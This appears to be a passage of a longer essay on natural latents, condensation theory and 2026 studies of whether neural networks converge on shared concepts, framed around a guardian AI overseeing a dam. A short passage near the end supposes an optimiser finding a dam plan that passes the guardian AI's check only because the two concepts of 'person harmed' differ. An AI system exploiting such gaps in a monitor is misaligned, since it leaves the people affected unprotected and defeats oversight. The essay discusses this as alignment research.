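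The theorem can show that a concept must translate, but not that it won't. The converse depends on the Bob who uses $X_1$ as his latent, an odd learner who has memorised half of the data instead of explaining it. A concept that fails the test isn't guaranteed to translate to every conceivable Bob, but the systems people actually build may share it anyway, because they have limited memory or learned from similar data.

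### Gases, coins and approximate agreement

Exact natural latents are rare, and Wentworth and Lorell expect the interesting ones to be approximate. Their standard example is a gas at equilibrium. Take two small chunks of it some distance apart. Each contains enough molecules to give a precise measurement of the temperature, while chaotic collisions wipe out nearly everything else that one chunk could reveal about the other. The temperature is therefore very nearly a natural latent. (If the pressure can vary too, the natural latent is the temperature and pressure together.)

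To say how near is near enough, the theorem measures errors in bits of entropy, where a fair coin that nobody has looked at counts as one bit of uncertainty. Let $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$ be the information that the two parts still share after someone learns the mediator $\Lambda$, and let $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ be the most uncertainty about $R$ that can remain after someone sees one part. Then

$$H(R \mid \Lambda) \le \epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\,\epsilon_{\text{red}}$$

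where the left side is the uncertainty about $R$ that remains for someone who knows $\Lambda$. The two copies of $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$ have different origins. Some of the remaining uncertainty would survive even a look at $X_1$, and this is at most $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$. The rest is information about $R$ that $X_1$ contains and $\Lambda$ lacks. Either $X_2$ contains it too, in which case it is part of $\epsilon_{\text{med}}$, or $X_2$ doesn't, in which case it is part of the other $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$.

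Wentworth and Lorell test this on a coin of unknown bias, with every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. Carol flips it 1,000 times and takes the median, which shows whether heads or tails came up more often, then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The bias is an exact mediator between the two batches, and the majority face is nearly redundant, because the batches almost always agree unless the bias is very close to one half. On average, someone who sees the second batch has only 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first. By the formula, someone who knows the bias then has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority, and a more careful calculation halves that bound to 0.058. Total ignorance would be 1 bit, so this is a good translation.

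The bound gets worse as the number of parts grows. With 1,000 rolls of a loaded die, Wentworth and Lorell recommend treating the first 500 rolls as one part and the last 500 as the other, which gives a much better guarantee than treating each roll as a separate part. The strength of the result therefore depends on how the rolls are divided, even though nobody disputes that the die's bias is the right concept.

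A concept can also fail by being too precise. The exact number of sixes in all 1,000 rolls isn't redundant, because neither block of 500 determines it. The two blocks give only roughly matching estimates of how often sixes come up. Similarly, if the gauge at one end of the reservoir is accurate to a centimetre and the gauge at the other only to five, the level they both give is precise only to five centimetres, even if the specification sets its limit at exactly 40 metres.

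Some systems have no useful natural latent. An exact one exists only when some quantity takes the same value in both parts and the parts are independent given that quantity. In an earlier version of the theory, Wentworth and Lorell give the example of two flips of a coin with unknown bias. The flips are independent given the bias, but a single flip reveals almost nothing about it. If every bias is equally likely, a constant comes within about 0.08 bits of qualifying, but only because the two flips have so little in common, and a constant is not a useful concept.

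### One world, several divisions

A world of four observed bits shows how much depends on the division. Let $C$ be whether the river is in flood, which a gauge in the village records as $C_1$ and a gauge some miles downstream records as $C_2$. Let $V$ be whether the villagers still tend their burial ground, which an observer can tell from fresh flowers on the graves, $V_1$, or from a well-trodden path, $V_2$. The records are perfect, so $C_1 = C_2 = C$ and $V_1 = V_2 = V$. For simplicity, let $C$ and $V$ be independent fair coins.

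We can divide the data by place, with everything from the village in one part, $\{C_1, V_1, V_2\}$, and the downstream gauge in the other, $\{C_2\}$. The natural latent is then $C$ alone. Either part determines it, and it accounts for everything the parts share. $V$ isn't redundant, because the downstream gauge gives no information about the burial ground.

Another way is to send two teams, each checking one gauge and one sign of the burial ground. The parts are then $\{C_1, V_1\}$ and $\{C_2, V_2\}$, and each team can work out both $C$ and $V$. The natural latent is $C$ and $V$ together, so every mediator Bob could use determines whether the villagers tend the burial ground.

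There are seven ways to divide four bits into two parts, and between them they produce every possible vocabulary:

| Division into two parts | What the natural latent contains |
|---|---|
| $C_1$ alone against the rest, or $C_2$ alone against the rest | $C$ |
| $V_1$ alone against the rest, or $V_2$ alone against the rest | $V$ |
| $\{C_1, V_1\}$ and $\{C_2, V_2\}$, or $\{C_1, V_2\}$ and $\{C_2, V_1\}$ | $C$ and $V$ |
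| $\{C_1, C_2\}$ and $\{V_1, V_2\}$ | Nothing, because the parts are already independent |

The valley and Alice's and Bob's predictions are the same in every row. Only the division changes, and whether $V$ is in the guaranteed vocabulary depends on it. Whoever chooses the division therefore has some control over which concepts the theorem covers.

When the data are divided by place, anyone can still compute $V$ by looking at the flowers. Alice can have a latent for it, and someone writing a specification can include a predicate for it. But Bob's latents are not guaranteed to include $V$. With this division $C$ by itself is a mediator, so Bob may use it as his only latent and treat the match between flowers and path as a bare regularity in the village data. Knowing $C$ provides no information about $V$. Bob still predicts the flowers and the path exactly as well as Alice does, since they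 give every set of observations the same probability.

Real instruments make errors, and small errors are surprisingly costly. Keep the division by place, but let the downstream gauge be wrong 10% of the time. Someone who sees only that gauge can guess $C$ correctly nine times out of ten, yet has about 0.47 bits of uncertainty left:

$$H(C \mid C_2) = -0.1\log_2 0.1 - 0.9\log_2 0.9 \approx 0.47$$

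So $C$, which contains only one bit, misses exact redundancy by nearly half a bit. The general formula then allows 0.94 bits of uncertainty, which is almost no guarantee. Because the village gauge is still perfect, a more careful calculation reduces this to 0.47 bits. The bound can't be reduced further, because Bob can use the faulty gauge's reading as his latent. $V$ is worse, missing exact redundancy by the whole bit.

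If the two teams have the same faulty gauge, both can still read $V$ exactly, so every mediator determines $V$ exactly, while $C$ again has only the weak guarantee. The burial ground now has the stronger guarantee, even though nothing like the physics of rivers underlies it.

### The 2023 critique and what later work answered

*Natural Abstractions*, the 2023 review of Wentworth's research programme by Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner, raised the dependence on a division as one of several objections. Its example is two particles on a line that are always both to the left of zero or both to the right. Their positions share information, because either one reveals which side the particles are on. But physicists often use an equally valid description, the pair's centre of mass and the distance between the particles. Of these two variables, only the centre of mass reveals the side, so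 the redundancy is gone. The four bits make the objection slightly stronger, because regrouping the same variables is enough to change the result.

Chan, Lang and Jenner also objected that the theory considered how much information a concept contains but not how a learner stores it. Cryptographers use functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If Bob's latent were Alice's scrambled by such a function, it would contain exactly the same information, but nobody could extract it in practice. Under Wentworth and Lorell's theorem, this would still count as a perfect translation. An auditor checking that a guardian AI and the people below a dam mean the same thing by "village" has to carry out the translation, not merely know that it exists.

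A third complaint was that Wentworth's main result at the time, the telephone theorem, describes what happens to information only in an infinite limit. As information passes along an increasingly long chain of variables, each piece is eventually either conserved perfectly or lost completely. The critics pointed out that the abstractions people care about apply at intermediate distances. The speed of a rotating gear, for example, matters to someone standing a few feet away, but noise makes it undetectable from another galaxy.

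The critics also found several of the programme's central claims unproven. No theorem showed that evolution or machine learning would select for learners with natural abstractions, or that these abstractions would be few, simple or divided into separate units. A learner could track a gear's speed and temperature, but it could also track weighted sums of the two, and the mathematics gave no reason to prefer the first pair. Many of the existing arguments were only sketches, and some were wrong. Wentworth told the critics that one proof he had announced didn't work, and that he now thought the statement itself was 80% likely to be false. The critics also worried that no major experiment had appeared two years after he announced a project to test the hypothesis.

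Later work by Wentworth and Lorell answers the objection about infinity well. Their theorem covers two parts at any finite distance, with a short, complete proof and explicit error bounds. It also corrects a defect in their earlier version, whose weaker redundancy condition allowed natural latents to include irrelevant noise. For example, a coin's bias combined with the rainfall in Honolulu on some future date counted as a natural latent for 1,000 flips. The new condition requires each part to determine the latent's value, which excludes the rainfall but also means that fewer latents qualify.

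The theorem still depends on the choice of variables, because it assumes that Alice and Bob agree on a division. It also doesn't separate one concept from another. In the example of the two teams, the natural latent is all the shared information together, so a learner who stored the answers to "is the river in flood?" and "do $C$ and $V$ have the same value?" would meet the condition just as well as one who stored $C$ and $V$. One reader of the earlier version noticed a related problem with very capable systems, which might replace the concept "tree" with a complete catalogue of tree types. The information about trees would all still be there, but it would no longer be easy to find.

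Wentworth and Lorell argue, but do not prove, that learners will select natural latents. A natural latent is the smallest possible mediator, so a learner with limited memory has a reason to store it and nothing more. It is also the largest redundant quantity, so a learner whose inputs sometimes fail has a reason to rely on it. Both reasons are sensible, but neither applies to a learner with plenty of memory and reliable inputs. Another reader thought that because the programme makes a claim about what all minds learn, it needed learning theory, which studies how much data and computation learning requires. One of the three critics later wrote in a retrospective that they still stood by the criticisms. The lack of experiments is a separate matter, since other researchers have compared the concepts inside trained AI systems without using this theory.

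### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation gives a more general guarantee of the same kind, with many latents instead of one. Demski (2025), in *Condensation*, explains it with an information desk. Visitors arrive with one or more questions from a known list, and the answers are in notebooks, each tagged with every question it helps to answer. A clerk must fetch every notebook with a relevant tag, and the aim is to keep the pile small. It helps to write shared material once and tag it with all the questions it helps to answer. For example, fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations, so a separate notebook on differential equations should have tags for questions on both subjects.

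In the formal version, the questions are given variables, the notebooks are latent variables, and a latent's tags are its scope. For any set of givens, one adds up the entropy of every latent whose scope includes at least one of them, counting only what each latent adds to those with wider scopes. This total is always at least the entropy of the givens in that set. If the two are equal for every set of givens, the latents form a perfect condensation.

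*Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives a small example. A coin flip selects a topic, animals or tools, and then each of three words is "cat" or "dog" if the topic is animals, or "hammer" or "saw" if it is tools. Storing each word separately takes 2 bits per word, so a question about the first two words requires 4 bits. But those two words contain only 3 bits of information together, because they share a topic. Storing the topic once, with all three words in its scope, and adding one bit for each word reduces the total for that question to 3 bits. If the topic's scope includes only the second and third words, the first word needs its own copy of the topic and the total goes back up to 4 bits. The scheme that needs the fewest bits is also the one that most people would call the right analysis.

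If two learners both reach a perfect condensation of the same givens, their concepts match. For each scope, all of one learner's latents with that scope or a wider one, taken together, determine the other learner's, and vice versa. Eisenstat also proves a theorem for imperfect condensations, with error terms that grow as the latents depart from the ideal structure. Gillen and Chiang (2026), in *A summary of condensation and its relation to natural latents*, show that the agreement between two natural latents is a special case of the theorem for perfect condensations.

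If each of the four bits is a separate part, there is no natural latent in Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 sense, because no single bit determines both $C$ and $V$. Condensation puts $C$ under the two gauges and $V$ under the two signs of the burial ground, and any other learner with a perfect condensation must also have $C$ and $V$ as separate items. This answers the complaint about lumps, at least in this case. But if the givens are the village bundle $\{C_1, V_1, V_2\}$ and the bundle $\{C_2\}$, $V$ is no longer guaranteed to be a separate concept. One learner can store $V$ under the village bundle, another can store whether $V$ and $C$ have the same value, and both score perfectly.

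So the dependence on a starting division remains, as people who work on the theory acknowledge. Demski notes that anyone who splits observations into variables has already imposed a conceptual frame, and prefers to treat the givens as the questions someone wants answered. Two learners with different questions then have no particular reason to end up with the same concepts. Kirchner ran into the problem while scoring features from small language models. With token positions as the givens, the method found shared concepts in the openings of children's stories, where the first few words often follow the same pattern, but none in random passages from the web. Kirchner thinks grammatical units might have worked better for the web text, and has not yet tested whether two good condensations of real data agree.

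Perfect condensation is also very demanding. An observer must be able to work out each latent from any single given in its scope, so a visitor who sees only the flowers must be able to tell whether the villagers tend the burial ground. Demski points out that some data have no good condensation, even approximately, and that the theory doesn't account for how much computation is needed.

In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), Eisenstat describes somewhat weaker conditions, under which working out a latent takes several observations, and calls for less artificial examples that meet them. One of his harder cases is a random walk, in which a quantity goes up or down by one at each step. One learner might summarise the walk by its value halfway through, then at the quarter points, and so on, while another uses slightly different points. Eisenstat doesn't expect their concepts to match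 one to one, but a few of the first learner's variables should be enough to estimate each of the second's. Translation between ontologies for a valley might well work this way, with several of Bob's concepts together expressing one of Alice's.

According to Demski, Eisenstat thinks Wentworth's theory is too objective because it suggests that there is one correct way to represent the world. Eisenstat would prefer an account of what learners have in common that doesn't assume this, one closer to convergent abstractions than to natural ones. Demski adds that the mathematics doesn't reflect this preference, because it picks out a correct set of concepts whenever its conditions hold.

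### Applying the conditions to a village

The theorem guarantees nothing about villages unless both learners make the same predictions about data in which the village appears. A hydrological model that never receives data about kinship or worship makes no predictions about them, so the theorem doesn't establish whether it has the concept. The error terms cover imperfect mediation and redundancy, but not differences between the learners' predictions. Even if the learners agree on predictions, a trained neural network may have no set of latents that fully explains what the parts of its data have in common, in which case the theorem doesn't cover it.

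Suppose these conditions hold, and the data about the valley consist of a parish register and farm accounts. The register lists marriages, baptisms and burials, and the accounts show who helped whom with the harvest. If the village is a causal cluster of the kind Boyd described, an observer could make a good guess from either source about which households belong to it. Membership of the village is then roughly redundant, and any mediator must come close to determining it. But membership probably isn't a mediator itself. Two households that marry into each other's families are also likely to help each other more than they help their other neighbours, and a list of members wouldn't explain that. If there is a natural latent here, it is probably more detailed, like the network of ties in the wide ontology for the dam.

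The burial ground has less support from these records. The register mentions it but the accounts don't, so it is like $V$ when the four bits are divided by place. This is true however much the graves matter to anyone. But suppose the two learners combine the register and the accounts and divide them by decade instead. Families bury their dead in the same place decade after decade, so either decade's records are enough to locate the burial ground, and any latent that explains what the two decades have in common must contain its location.

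## Whether AI models converge on the same concepts

The theorem about natural latents covers only learners that make the same predictions and divide their data in the same way. Real AI systems may do neither, so researchers have also tested convergence by comparing how trained neural networks internally organise the same inputs. Most of this work concerns the Platonic representation hypothesis. The tests published in 2026 partly conflict, but together they give premise 1 fair support for AI systems that learned from similar human data. They provide much less evidence about learners in general.

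### The Platonic representation hypothesis

A neural network converts each input into a long list of numbers, called its representation of that input, and similar inputs usually get similar representations. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) proposed in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks with different objectives and different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They reasoned that photographs and sentences both result from the same underlying events, so a network that models either kind of data well enough should also model those events. As evidence, they reported that when a language model is more capable, the captions it represents similarly are more often those whose photographs a vision model also represents similarly.

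This is close to premise 1, with the world itself as the cause of the agreement. It would also matter to engineers. Koepke and colleagues (2026) point out in *Back into Plato's Cave* that if every kind of data leads to the same representation, developers might as well use text, the most convenient kind.

### Neighbours and global geometry

Researchers compare two networks by looking at how each one relates the inputs to one another. They can't compare the networks number by number, because one may use 768 numbers for each input and the other 4,096, and the tenth number in one need not mean the same thing as the tenth in the other.

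One method looks at nearest neighbours. Take 1,000 photographs with captions. For each photograph, find the ten others that the vision model represents most similarly, and for its caption, find the ten others that the language model represents most similarly. The score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common:

$$\text{neighbour overlap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|N_A(i) \cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

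Here $n$ is the number of inputs, $k$ is the number of neighbours, and $N_A(i)$ is the set of neighbours of input $i$ in model A. Two unrelated models would share about 1% of their neighbours by chance.

The other common method, centered kernel alignment or CKA, uses the similarities between all pairs of inputs, including pairs that have little in common. Each model gets a table of these similarities, from which the researcher subtracts the row and column averages to obtain $\bar K_A$ and $\bar K_B$. The score is

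$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\langle \bar K_A, \bar K_B \rangle}{\lVert \bar K_A \rVert \, \lVert \bar K_B \rVert}$$

where the top line multiplies matching entries and adds up the results. A score of 1 means that the two tables are the same apart from scale.

The two methods can give very different answers. Suppose each model places six photographs on a line. Model A puts two photographs of graves at 0 and 1, two of dams at 10 and 11, and two of markets at 20 and 21. Model B swaps the dams and the markets. Every photograph has the same nearest neighbour in both models, so with $k = 1$ the neighbour overlap is 1, the maximum, but the CKA is only 0.25. Both models put photographs of the same kind of thing next to each other, but graves are closer to dams in model A and closer to markets in model B.

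Neither method tests for natural latents. Both depend on distances, whereas Wentworth and Lorell's guarantee depends only on information. If a network stored a concept in a badly distorted space, the concept's neighbours and distances might match no other network's, but the network would still have the concept and someone could still translate it. Low similarity is therefore weaker evidence against premise 1 than it seems.

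### The dispute over calibration

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) also shows that CKA rises with a network's width, the number of values in each representation, even when two networks have nothing in common. For random representations of width $d$, the expected score is roughly $d/(n+d)$. With $n = 1{,}000$ inputs, two random networks of width 1,000 would score about 0.5, and two of width 4,000 about 0.8. Larger models are usually wider, so they would seem to converge even if they learned nothing. Neighbour overlap has much less of this problem, because its chance level for $k$ neighbours is $k/(n-1)$ at any width.

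Network depth also inflates similarity scores. Because nobody knows in advance which layers should match, researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best score. This gives 144 chances of a lucky match between two 12-layer networks, and 2,304 between two 48-layer networks.

Gröger and colleagues correct both errors by shuffling the inputs, so that each photograph gets some other photograph's caption. They repeat the whole comparison many times on shuffled data, including the search for the best layers, and find a threshold $c$ that chance rarely exceeds. The calibrated score is

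$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(0,\; \frac{s - c}{1 - c}\right)$$

so a raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2. Across 204 pairings of a vision model with a language model, the growth of global similarity with model size largely disappeared after this correction. Neighbour overlap kept its growth, although the distances between neighbours did not match. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on which inputs are near which others and not on a complete common geometry.

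Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction can remove a real trend. The threshold comes from the best score any pair of layers reaches on shuffled data, and chance scores are highest in layers that spread their inputs over many dimensions. One such layer can raise the threshold for the whole model, even if the real agreement is in another layer. In LLaMA-1, a family of language models of several sizes, calibration changed the measured trend from 0.68 to −0.85, turning apparent convergence into apparent divergence. When Shi and colleagues instead calibrated one fixed layer, halfway through the network or at the end, the trend kept its original direction. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

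Each group's criticism of the other's preferred scores seems right. Raw global scores exaggerate convergence and calibrated maximum scores may hide it, so neither is good evidence on its own. Neither criticism undermines neighbour overlap, the measure that Huh and colleagues mainly relied on. But as Shi and colleagues point out, Huh and colleagues' hypothesis implied agreement about all distances, and their evidence showed only agreement about neighbours, which is much weaker.

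The two measures that Gröger and colleagues compared also differ in more than one way, according to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026). Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. To separate the two differences, You and colleagues added a global measure that ignores exact distances. It counts the links that two models' minimum spanning trees share, where a minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that connects all the inputs. They then made versions of neighbour overlap and the tree measure that give less credit for a shared link when the models disagree about its length. A link with a 10% disagreement still gets about 91% of the credit at the most tolerant setting, but less than 0.01% at the middle setting.

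Shared links became more common as models became more capable, both among neighbours and in the spanning tree. When You and colleagues compared link lengths more strictly, agreement weakened and the trend flattened. Comparisons of video with text showed the same pattern. But the spanning-tree result is shaky evidence of global agreement, because the tree always includes the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. Shi and colleagues found that such links made up about 88% of those shared by the vision and language models. The other shared links were more common than expected by chance but showed no clear trend with model size.

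Agreement about which things are more similar would still be useful to a specification's author. For example, two models might agree that a walled churchyard is more like a typical burial ground than a field with three unmarked graves is. But a predicate also needs a boundary. Models that agree on the order of similarity but not on distances could put the boundary in different places, so that only one of them counts the field as a burial ground.

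### Pictures, captions and larger tests

Huh and colleagues used a small set of photographs, each with its own caption. In a larger set, each photograph has closer matches, and vision and language models match items on different details. In one example from Koepke and colleagues, a vision model matches a photograph of a car with one of another car in the same pose, while a language model matches the photograph's caption with one about the same model of car in any pose. When the set grew but the number of neighbours compared stayed fixed, the overlap between the two models' neighbours fell sharply. Koepke and colleagues concluded that the models share only coarse structure.

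Shi and colleagues trace at least part of the collapse to the test. The ten nearest neighbours among 1,000 photographs are the closest 1%, but among 100,000 they are the closest 0.01%, so the larger test requires much finer agreement. When the number of neighbours grows in proportion to the set, the overlap stays nearly stable. This doesn't really contradict Koepke and colleagues, since models that agree about the closest 1% but not the closest 0.01% do share only coarse structure. Coarse structure may be enough for concepts like "car" or "river", but it is less likely to be enough to distinguish a burial ground from a park with old stones in it.

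Koepke and colleagues also found that the trend levels off, with newer and stronger language models matching vision models no better than earlier ones do. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) finds that the trend does continue for newer models if the captions are clean and informative enough. It also finds that separately trained vision and language models can match each other better than the two halves of a system built to connect pictures with words, but still far less well than two vision models or two language models do.

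Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) expect that gap to persist however large models become. In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, they report that no linear transformation (a combination of rotating, stretching and similar operations) aligns existing vision and language representations, and they attribute the mismatch to the data. A photograph of a valley, for instance, contains the exact outline of every hill, which few captions would mention, while a caption may give a family's name, which no photograph could show. The mismatch also has practical effects. Systems that combine vision and language fail at some tasks that people find easy, and Gideoni and colleagues found fewer such failures in systems whose two halves matched better.

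*Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) finds that language models with publicly available weights agree strongly about the overall layout of a set of sentences and less about each sentence's immediate neighbours. This is roughly the reverse of what Gröger and colleagues found for pictures and text. Both results can be true, because two language models read the same sentence, while a vision model and a language model receive different information about a scene. But together they make it hard to say in general which kind of structure converges.

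### Similar representations and different answers

Some of the similarity between networks does not come from learning. *Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared 16 language models from 8 families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness. Pairs of trained models had an average CKA of 0.612, while pairs of untrained models, whose weights were still random, scored 0.864.

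Taken at face value, the scores suggest that training made the models less alike. However, Usama and Chang used CKA without calibration. The formula for random representations gives about 0.83 on 800 inputs for two networks of width 4,000 that have nothing in common, so the untrained models' score may be mostly an artefact. Trained networks often concentrate their representations in fewer dimensions, which would lower their chance score. The comparison therefore doesn't show that learning makes models less alike, but it does show that a raw score of 0.6 or even 0.8 doesn't prove that two models have learned the same concepts.

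Other results from the same experiments are harder to dismiss. The models' representations were more similar on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on problems that most got right (0.830). Neighbour overlap, which width barely affects, showed the same pattern (0.645 against 0.584). If models converged because they were all getting closer to reality, their representations should be more similar on the problems they get right. This did happen in mathematics, where CKA was 0.89 on easy problems and 0.76 on hard ones. Usama and Chang suggest that there are few correct ways to do arithmetic, so models that succeed have to work alike, whereas a common-sense question allows several good approaches. They proposed this guess after seeing the data, but it fits the idea that convergence is strongest where the problem leaves a learner the least choice.

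They also split each model's layers at the first point where a simple classifier could predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. The models processed problems similarly before that point, where the average CKA between them was 0.875, and differently after it, where the average was only 0.274. Width alone can't explain the drop, because the early and late layers of these models are equally wide.

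Usama and Chang then tested whether the models used the information they shared. A classifier trained to predict whether one model's answers were correct was right 66% of the time on another model's answers, while always guessing the more common outcome would have been right 62.9% of the time. Deleting the relevant part of the representation changed between 1.5% and 5.5% of answers. So many models can contain the same information and be little influenced by it. For example, two guardian AIs could both represent the burial ground below a dam, and one might still approve a plan that floods it.

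Similarity between models' representations also doesn't establish what they represent. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, apply a problem that the philosopher Jerry Fodor raised about minds. If a horse in poor light triggers the same internal state as a dog, that state could be a mistaken representation of a dog or a correct representation of "dog or horse in poor light". Correlation can't settle which, and measures like CKA record only correlations. Two models that group all the churchyards in a set of photographs may have the concept of a burial ground, or they may both have the concept of upright stones in grass, in which case both will miss an unmarked grave. Landau and Keren think researchers need to find out how a model uses a representation, for example by tracing which other parts of the network depend on it.

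Any claim that two models have "the same" representation also depends on which differences count. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, argue that researchers should specify these differences in advance. Two models can count as different if researchers ignore only rotations of a representation, but as the same if they ignore stretching too. The person running the test is therefore also making a choice about concepts.

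### World models with different vision systems

A guardian AI relies on a world model, but most of the evidence so far concerns networks that classify pictures or predict text. More relevant evidence comes from *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, for which Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained world models in five simulated environments. The tasks were finding a way through a maze, getting past a wall, pushing a block, moving a rope and gathering loose particles. In each world model, a fixed vision network turned images into numbers, and a predictor learned how those numbers would change after an action. The predictors all had the same design, but the vision networks were very different. One had learned to match pictures with text, one to fill in missing parts of images, and several to tell images apart without labels. These all used the transformer design, which is also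 standard in language models. The last was a ResNet, an older design that scans an image with small filters.

Li and colleagues chose the predictor that planned best overall as a reference and measured how many neighbours the others shared with it as training went on. In most environments, the predictors with transformer-based vision became more like the reference, but those with the ResNet did not. The convergence did not come only from the vision networks, because similarity usually fell when the predictor first began to transform their output and rose again only as it learned to predict. Li and colleagues also joined the early layers of one predictor to the later layers of another through a small adapter, and for several pairs the combined system could still plan well.

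In the maze, the ResNet succeeded 76% of the time, slightly more often than three of the larger transformer-based systems, but its representations were the least similar to the reference. At least in that environment, two systems of about equal ability had learned to represent the same simple world differently. The block-pushing result is weaker evidence against the hypothesis, which concerns capable models, because the ResNet succeeded at that task only 26% of the time, compared with 90% for the reference.

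This is the best evidence in the group that learning to predict the same world makes learners' representations more similar, and also that a learner's design can prevent this. But the learners were not very diverse. The predictors had identical designs and learned from the same simulations, and every vision network had already been trained on images that people had collected.

### Natural and convergent abstractions

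These models may agree because they have learned natural abstractions, or they may share merely convergent ones because people trained similar networks on similar data. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* (2026), a blog post, defends the second, less ambitious explanation by comparing learning with evolution. Sharks, dolphins and extinct reptiles called ichthyosaurs all developed nearly the same shape because they all needed to swim fast and all had backbones. Squid hunt in the same water without a backbone and look very different. The streamlined shape is therefore a good solution for an animal with a backbone, and what evolves in the sea depends on what was there before.

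The post lists conditions that learners can share, from general to specific. Everything in the universe obeys the same physics. Humans and most robots deal with objects about a metre across and events that last about a second. They may have similar senses, and AI systems also learn from human writing and pictures. The more of these conditions two learners share, the more concepts they should share. Aliens that shared only physics with people would probably still have the concepts of arithmetic, geometry and persistent objects. If they were also about our size, they would probably have the concepts of containers, tools and boundaries, and if they studied human records, they would have those of money and promises.

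On this view, the agreement that Huh and colleagues measured is expected and proves little about the structure of the world, because people chose what was worth photographing and what was worth mentioning in captions. If a vision model and a language model both have the concept of a car, the most likely reason is that people photograph cars and write about them.

Agreement on ordinary examples can also be superficial, as adversarial images show. These are pictures altered very slightly to make a network misclassify them. A person still sees an apple with some faint noise, while the network classifies it as a toaster with high confidence. The person and the network agreed on almost every normal photograph of an apple, even though their concepts were different. Ordinary photography would be unlikely to produce such an image, but a deliberate search found one quickly.

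According to the post, Fort and colleagues trained networks to classify each picture consistently at several resolutions at once. The networks became much harder to fool, and the attacks that still worked began to make sense to people. An attack that turned a cloud into a mountain had to add a dark outline and use the white of the cloud as snow, and one that turned an elephant into a dinosaur made it green and gave it spikes. So networks can learn a concept of a mountain much closer to the human one, but in this case they needed a particular design as well as the right data.

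Goodhart's law also applies to a guardian AI's concepts. An AI system that searches millions of dam plans may settle on one that passes the guardian AI's check only because the guardian AI's concept of "person harmed" differs from the human one. Agreement between two guardian AIs on 10,000 typical plans is poor evidence that they will agree on the plan such a search selects.

A commenter on the post defends the stronger hypothesis, arguing that the most important conditions are the need to predict well and the need to save time and memory, which nearly every learner faces. Learners with different senses should therefore share many abstractions, although each may also have some odd ones. The commenter accepts that if learners must have much more in common than these two needs, the hypothesis becomes weaker and less interesting. Another commenter thinks the answer depends on the environment.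 Learners trained on chess should end up with similar concepts, but in a strategy game where players can combine the pieces of the world in many ways, early accidents can have more influence on what a learner picks up.

The evidence from 2026 fits the less ambitious explanation slightly better. If the world alone determined the concepts, the ResNet should have caught up with the other vision networks in the maze, and representations of pictures and text should be closer than they are. But these results are not a fair test of the commenter's reply, because the ResNet was trained for only a limited time and two networks can contain the same information in different geometries.

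### The observer's part in describing a gas

The state of a gas is the usual example of an abstraction that depends on the world alone, but some philosophers of physics would object that it also depends on the observer's choices. Boltzmann defined entropy by counting the microscopic arrangements of molecules that look the same at a large scale. Positions and velocities vary continuously, so there are infinitely many arrangements, and a physicist has to group them into cells and count the cells to get a finite number. The laws of motion don't determine how to do this grouping, which is called coarse-graining. The entropy of an isolated gas increases only in the coarse-grained description, and never increases if it is calculated from the exact probabilities without cells.

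Temperature has a related problem. In a simple gas, it corresponds to the average kinetic energy of the molecules, but the light in a hot furnace also has a temperature and contains no molecules. The critic says that if no single microscopic property underlies temperature everywhere, then temperature is a useful human summary and not a division that already exists in nature.

Wentworth's *The Plan* (2025) gives the best answer to whether AI models converge on the same concepts. In a box of gas, as in his earlier example of balls in a box, chaos soon leaves an observer with only the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box for predicting what the gas will do. Wentworth stresses that this is true for a human, an alien or a superintelligence, because chaos destroys the other information. He calls this a "territory-first" argument because it is mostly about the physical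 system rather than the mind that studies it.

The objection is stronger against entropy than against energy. The total energy of a gas and the number of molecules in it don't depend on the choice of cells. Even for entropy, some of the freedom in choosing cells is harmless. Halving the width of every cell adds the same amount to the entropy of every state with the same number of molecules, so the differences in entropy between those states don't change.

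Wentworth's argument still assumes that the observer measures with limited precision, as any real observer does, and wants to predict the gas after many collisions. Someone who wants to know what the air in a room will do in the next hundredth of a second needs to track sound waves, which the total energy doesn't describe. But once the observer has picked a timescale, the gas determines which summary works. Even someone who cared only about the position of one molecule would soon be unable to predict it better than the usual three quantities allow.

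A gas is a convincing example of a natural abstraction, but an unusually easy one, because molecular chaos wipes out most of the information about it and leaves an observer almost nothing to choose from. Much more information about a village survives. Family names, land boundaries, debts, old quarrels and the locations of graves can all last for generations, and each helps to predict something. A learner with limited memory has to choose which of these to keep, and its choice will probably depend on what it is trying to predict.

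### Learners that share neither data nor scale

A weaker version of premise 1 is well supported for AI systems trained on human pictures and text. These systems increasingly agree about which things are alike, at least at a coarse level, and more so when they have the same kind of input and similar designs. The evidence doesn't establish that they agree about exact boundaries, or that they would still agree while an optimiser searched for exceptions. The weaker version may be the relevant one for a near-future guardian AI, because its developers will almost certainly train it on human data.

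The evidence does not justify calling an ontology "natural", or defending it on the grounds that any learner would have chosen it. Wentworth describes the study of how minds and networks come to represent the structure of the world as much less developed than his work on physical systems. He would like researchers to train networks of several designs on several datasets and see what they have in common. The 2026 tests have begun to do this, but over a narrow range.

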